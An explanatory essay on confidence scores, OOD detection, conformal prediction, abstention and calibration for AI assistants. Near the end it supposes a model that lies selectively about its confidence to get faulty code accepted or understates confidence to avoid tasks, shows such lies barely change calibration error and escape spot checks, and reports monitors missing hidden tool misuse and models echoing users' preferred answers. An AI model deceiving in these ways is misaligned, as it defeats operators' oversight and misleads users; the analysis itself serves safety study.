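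None of the detectors could distinguish the legal texts from the translation model's training data. An OOD benchmark counts every such miss as a failure, but the model translated these texts well, and they were the last to be rejected under the combined score. Accepting them was the right choice for deciding which translations to show, so OOD detection and error detection need separate tests.

### Finding wrong answers with OOD methods

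Some researchers skip the question of familiarity and use OOD methods to look for errors directly. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each token a model writes as the decision of a classifier with a very large number of classes. One of their two scores, fDBD, measures how far the final activations would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the leading one:

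$$d_c = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\text{top}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit and $w$ is the vector of weights that produces it. If the logits are 5 and 3 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, the distance is 1. Liu and colleagues average this distance over the most likely alternatives, adjust it for the size of the activations, and then average it over all the tokens in the reply. A small result means the model was close to writing something else.

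Liu and colleagues tested two open assistants, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematics problems. fDBD told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78, and it beat the best of ten other methods by 1 to 4.5 points in every test. Methods that sample several answers were at a disadvantage, because they had only three samples per question. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, fDBD reached 0.68 with the smaller model, against 0.64 for perplexity, so it can find some errors on familiar subjects. Liu and colleagues say that its advantage can shrink on trivia, where answers are only a few tokens long.

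This is good evidence for a new way to compute confidence, but weak evidence that wrong answers come from unfamiliar inputs. In their other score, NCI, Liu and colleagues replaced the average activations of the training data with a point calculated from the model's weights. On the common-sense questions, this raised the smaller model's AUROC from 0.628, slightly worse than perplexity, to 0.661. The adapted scores have no reference distribution, so they measure how decisively the model chose its tokens rather than how unusual the input was.

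Methods that aim to detect unfamiliar inputs may be poor at finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which concerns models that combine several kinds of input, cites recent studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting a model's failures.

### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Liu and colleagues assume that OOD detection and hallucination detection both amount to measuring a model's uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a distance score measures whether the activations are unusual and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

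In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy without needing to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Dog photographs therefore produced much the same activations as cat photographs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Even when the activations contain the distinction, a detector may give too much weight to irrelevant directions. In larger image models, Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger.

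A classifier's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. The classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar photograph that contains several objects, and confident about an unfamiliar one that shares enough features with a known class. Li and colleagues found the same misplaced confidence on unfamiliar text. They trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset for this task and more than 92% from a dataset built from questions and answers.

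They make a similar argument against using likelihood alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

A model of familiar data supplies only the denominator of the ratio, which is the input's likelihood among familiar data. In their example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank larger numbers as less familiar and reach 0.92.

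Some common remedies have drawbacks. The members of an ensemble agree more as the amount of familiar training data grows, even though they can still receive unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests, but it made one image classifier more than ten points less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to decide whether a model needs to detect a change or cope with it.

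The strongest reply is that an operator wants to prevent errors, so a score can be useful even if it misjudges which distribution an input came from. Ren and colleagues' combined score improved the selection of summaries and translations even though neither of its parts reliably indicated quality on its own. BART's failure to flag the second dataset may also have been harmless, because both datasets use the same three labels and the model could have labeled many of the unfamiliar examples correctly.

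Language models also differ from the image classifiers that most of the evidence comes from. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about an aeroplane, but an assistant can correctly answer a question unlike any in its training. Pretraining also gives the assistant a broader set of features. The likelihood ratio used by Zhang and colleagues estimates the ratio that Li and colleagues call for, but the estimate can be poor, as it was for the spam messages. The guard models in the MOOD tests still missed most unforeseen failures.

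The objection shows that a detector's failure to flag an input doesn't prove that the input is familiar, let alone that the answer is right. It is also a reason to teach an assistant to handle a rare dialect rather than flag everyone who uses it. The reply supports using an OOD score more narrowly, as one of several predictors of error, provided that it improves predictions on graded answers. Ren and colleagues' score would pass that test on a mixture of news, conversations and Reddit stories, but not on BBC articles alone.

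## What can an operator safely do with these scores?

An operator can use confidence scores to decide which answers to show, and a detector's alarms to decide which conversations to review. How many answers to withhold and how many conversations to review depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how rare the problem is.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual rule is to show an answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise to abstain or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Raising the threshold reduces the error rate among the answers shown, but it reduces coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers.

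Suppose a well-calibrated assistant receives 1,000 questions, 200 at each of five confidence levels: 95%, 90%, 80%, 65% and 40%. A wrong answer costs the operator £40. Passing a question to a person, who always gets it right, costs £6.

| Lowest confidence shown | Answers shown | Wrong | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 260 | 26.0% | £10,400 |
| 65% | 800 | 140 | 17.5% | £6,800 |
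| 80% | 600 | 70 | 11.7% | £5,200 |
| 90% | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | £4,800 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | £5,200 |
| None shown | 0 | 0 | – | £6,000 |

The best threshold follows from the two costs. Showing an answer with probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average, and passing it on costs $C_{\text{pass}}$. Showing it is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

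Here the threshold is 1 − 6/40, or 0.85, so the total cost is lowest when the assistant answers only at 90% confidence or above. If an error cost £400, the threshold would be 0.985 and the operator should pass on every question. Kalai and colleagues proposed benchmark penalties based on the same trade-off.

A stronger model makes mistakes too. If it answers a share $e$ of the passed questions wrongly and costs $C_{\text{model}}$ per question, the threshold becomes $1 - e - C_{\text{model}}/C_{\text{error}}$. With an error rate of 9% and a cost of 40p, the threshold is 0.90. The operator has to measure $e$ on the questions the first assistant passes on, because they are probably harder than average.

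Both formulas assume calibrated confidence. If answers at 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, showing one costs £8 on average, more than the £6 for a person. An operator with graded answers can avoid this by trying several thresholds on them and keeping the cheapest. This works even when the percentages are wrong, as long as they rank answers well and future questions resemble the graded ones. The wording of the request for confidence must also stay the same, because rewording it moved some answers across an 80% threshold in the tests by Meyer and colleagues.

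The same tests show how much a good ranking can reduce errors among the answers shown. Meyer and colleagues averaged the error rate over every level of coverage, from showing only the most confident answer to showing all 99. DeepSeek Flash got 9.1% of the questions wrong, so a random order would average about 9.1% and a perfect one about 0.5%. Ordering by the confidence written with the answer gave 0.9%, and ordering by agreement with three more samples gave 4.6%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two methods gave 0.9% and 3.3%. These estimates are rough because there were so few errors, but they suggest that on ordinary trivia a threshold on written confidence can remove most mistakes while withholding a modest share of answers.

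### When most alarms are false

Confidence thresholds deal with errors that are fairly common. Dangerous conversations are rare, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations are bad, and that a monitor has a recall of 45%, close to the best average in the MOOD tests, and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the 1,000 bad conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations are bad, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

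$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

A flagged conversation is still 43 times as likely to be bad as an average one, so the alarm is informative. But even if the monitor caught every bad conversation, only 9% of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% at the current recall would raise precision to 31%, though a stricter threshold usually lowers recall as well.

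At a precision of 4%, sensible responses take little effort and are easy to undo. The operator can save the conversation for later analysis, send it to a slower and more careful monitor, or ask the user to confirm before the assistant transfers money or deletes a file. Suspending every flagged account would punish users over about 22 acceptable conversations for each bad one. Reading all the flagged conversations would take reviewers about 520 hours at three minutes each, so a small operator could review only a sample.

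A second check can raise precision considerably. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and only 5% of the false ones, 405 correct and about 500 false alarms remain. That is a precision of about 45%, high enough to justify having a person read each one. However, the second check has to achieve those rates on flagged conversations, including the harmless ones that the first monitor wrongly flagged. A similar model trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

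Checking the flagged conversations will not find the 550 bad ones that the monitor missed. Of the conversations it did not flag, 0.056% are bad, compared with 0.1% overall, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. The overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. In the MOOD tests, a Mahalanobis detector set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged nearly all the harmless ones in Swahili. Refusing every flagged request would have denied service to almost everyone using that language.

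### Conformal prediction

An operator may want a promise about error rates instead of an estimate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses a threshold from graded examples and guarantees how often the result will be right. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it does not need a model's logits, so it also suits closed assistants. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the factual claims in an assistant's answers. The method has four steps:

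1. Collect $n$ questions like those the assistant will face, and have it answer them.
2. Split each answer into separate claims, score how likely each claim is to be true, and mark which ones are true.
3. For each answer, find its safe threshold, the lowest one at which it and every higher threshold leave only true claims.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ safe thresholds, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. Delete every claim in new answers that scores below it.

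Suppose an assistant writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw (score 0.9), won two Nobel Prizes (0.8), died in 1936 (0.4) and had two daughters (0.3). She died in 1934, so the safe threshold is just above 0.4. Deleting every claim below that threshold also removes the true claim about her daughters.

With nine graded answers and a failure rate of 20%, the operator takes the eighth smallest safe threshold. The safe threshold of a new answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so every remaining claim is true with a probability of at least 80%. In general,

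$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit assumes that no two safe thresholds are equal, and that joining the remaining claims into a text neither adds nor removes claims. The lower limit holds even when the scores are bad, because an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, but the scores must be good for the answers to stay useful.

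Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three sources: requests for biographies, real Google queries and mathematics problems. They marked the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier marking by crowdworkers. Their best practical score was the number of alternative answers, out of five, that contained the claim, with GPT-4's stated confidence as a tie-breaker. Deleting around half of the claims raised the share of biographies with no unsupported claims from about 25% to 80%. On the Google queries, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and on mathematics, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

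The shorter answers could still be informative. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. Deleting steps from a mathematical solution is riskier, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes the original scoring as independent, meaning it judges each claim separately.

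The 80% guarantee holds on average over questions and possible sets of graded examples, so it may not hold for each kind of question or for every operator who follows the steps. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The results closely matched the targets on average, but individual results typically varied by about nine points, partly because each half contained only 25 answers.

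### When the questions change

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means the graded examples and the new question are equally likely in any order. This holds if all of them are random draws from the same source. It fails if the inputs shift after the operator sets the threshold.

Suppose that 90% of the people in the graded biographies are well known and 10% are obscure. After filtering, 85% of the biographies of well-known people and 35% of those of obscure people are free of false claims, or 80% overall. If half of the requests later concern obscure people, the overall figure falls to 60%, even though the model and the threshold are the same. The operator will have no warning unless someone grades new answers or notices that the requests have changed.

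An operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by reweighting the graded examples before choosing the threshold. In this example, each obscure person would count five times as much as before, and each well-known person a little over half as much. The correction needs enough examples of the kind that has become more common. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays fixed. The news about Maduro changed the correct answers to some questions, so reweighting questions from 2025 would not have corrected for it.

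An OOD detector can check whether new requests still resemble the graded ones. If the share of flagged requests rises, the operator should grade a fresh sample and recalculate the threshold. This requires far less precision than judging individual conversations, because the operator is only looking for a change in that share. The detector can still miss a change that doesn't affect how requests are worded.

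### Questions that should not get an answer

A threshold works only if the assistant's confidence falls when it should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants abstain without being asked for a confidence score. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgment, concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary detail or be unclear about what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise all count as abstaining.

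Across 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost absent on a medical set with missing information. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at about the same rate on average. The models' main error was answering when they should have abstained, and they seldom made the opposite error.

Training for reasoning made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved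 its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or lower. The same test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

These findings fit the argument that rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention. However, the 24% figure is not direct evidence for it, because developers had fine-tuned both reasoning models on written examples of reasoning. Tülu 3, a family of open models with a version available from each stage of training, provides stronger evidence. Instruction tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except when the question lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then reduced abstention.

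The marking adds some uncertainty. A small language model decided whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human markers 88% of the time, but the researchers checked this only on replies from two models without reasoning training. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reports that a reasoning model's internal state can indicate that a problem is unsolvable even when the model fails to abstain. That resembles the gap Miao and Ungar found between a model's activations and the confidence it writes.

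All of these models are at least a generation old, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants. An operator can measure it by removing a necessary fact from real questions and counting how often the assistant points out the gap. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because a more accurate model may abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain appropriately, without making them noticeably more likely to refuse answerable questions.

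### How people read expressed confidence

An operator can also show users the uncertainty and let them decide whether to trust an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 participants. Each participant read explanations of 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

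With the models' normal explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence did so fairly well:

| AUROC for right and wrong answers | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also overestimated how often the models were right. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, and participants used to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

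In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with the confidence of the wording. They also rose with length, although long explanations did not help people recognise wrong answers (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence). An operator who wants users to notice uncertainty therefore has a reason to keep explanations short.

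Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People might trust such an assistant's "I am sure" more as they gained experience with it.

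Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them did not know enough to correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Users therefore need a way to act on a warning, such as a source to check or a specialist to ask. Participants were not allowed to look up the short answers, so the study doesn't show how much a warning would help someone who could.

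Meyer and colleagues warn that people shown a precise percentage may trust it too much, even when average calibration is good. In their test of biographical claims, one of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 90%. They recommend using confidence to decide which claims to verify, not as proof that a claim is true.

### Is calibration a safety measure?

Some researchers doubt that progress on common safety tests reflects anything except more capable models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this across dozens of models. They use the title word for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. For calibration, the result depended entirely on the metric:

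| Correlation with accuracy | Language models (MMLU) | Image models (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Because the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy, a developer could report a better score for every new model and describe it as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend the root-mean-square calibration error instead, although they say the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

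The low correlation supports treating calibration as distinct from capability, but it does not show that a well-calibrated model is safer, since the model's confidence may still not help an operator find its mistakes. Ren, Basart and colleagues say that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. The AUROC or the error rate at a chosen coverage would be more useful to an operator, though either could also correlate with capability.

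Calibration and out-of-distribution detection scores would still be useful to an operator if they correlated with general capability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines reliability as performing intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, so accuracy is part of it. A hospital that wants fewer wrong doses benefits from a more reliable assistant whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. The correlation matters more to someone deciding which research to fund, because a property that improves with capability will probably improve anyway. These positions are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about whether "safety" should mean a benefit to users or a separate research goal. More capable models can also bring new dangers that better calibration does not reduce, such as greater knowledge of how to make weapons.

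A more serious limit is that calibration tests compare a model's stated confidence with the facts, so they cannot show whether that confidence matches the model's internal estimate. A model with a reason to mislead, for example to get faulty code accepted, could report its confidence accurately in almost every case and lie only when doing so served that goal.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence, and 20 of them are deliberately false. If the rest are perfectly calibrated, the false ones raise the ECE by only about 0.002, less than a third of the ECE OpenAI measured for pretrained GPT-4, which was very well calibrated. A random check of 500 answers would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. The model could avoid detection more often if it could tell which answers people were likely to check. It could also understate its confidence to avoid a task or to have someone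 else do it.

Neither activation probes nor OOD detectors can yet reliably detect deliberate deception. Researchers trained the accuracy probes described earlier on ordinary mistakes, so the results do not show that such probes would detect a deliberate lie. In the MOOD tests, monitors built on Gemma 2 9B caught at most 8.5% of the conversations in which an assistant used a tool against the user and hid it. Greater capability may not help either, since Ren, Basart and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to prefer.

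An operator can still use stated confidence to find ordinary mistakes. But before letting a model act without review, the operator needs evidence that does not depend on the model's own statements, such as independent tests of its code or the original documents behind a factual claim.
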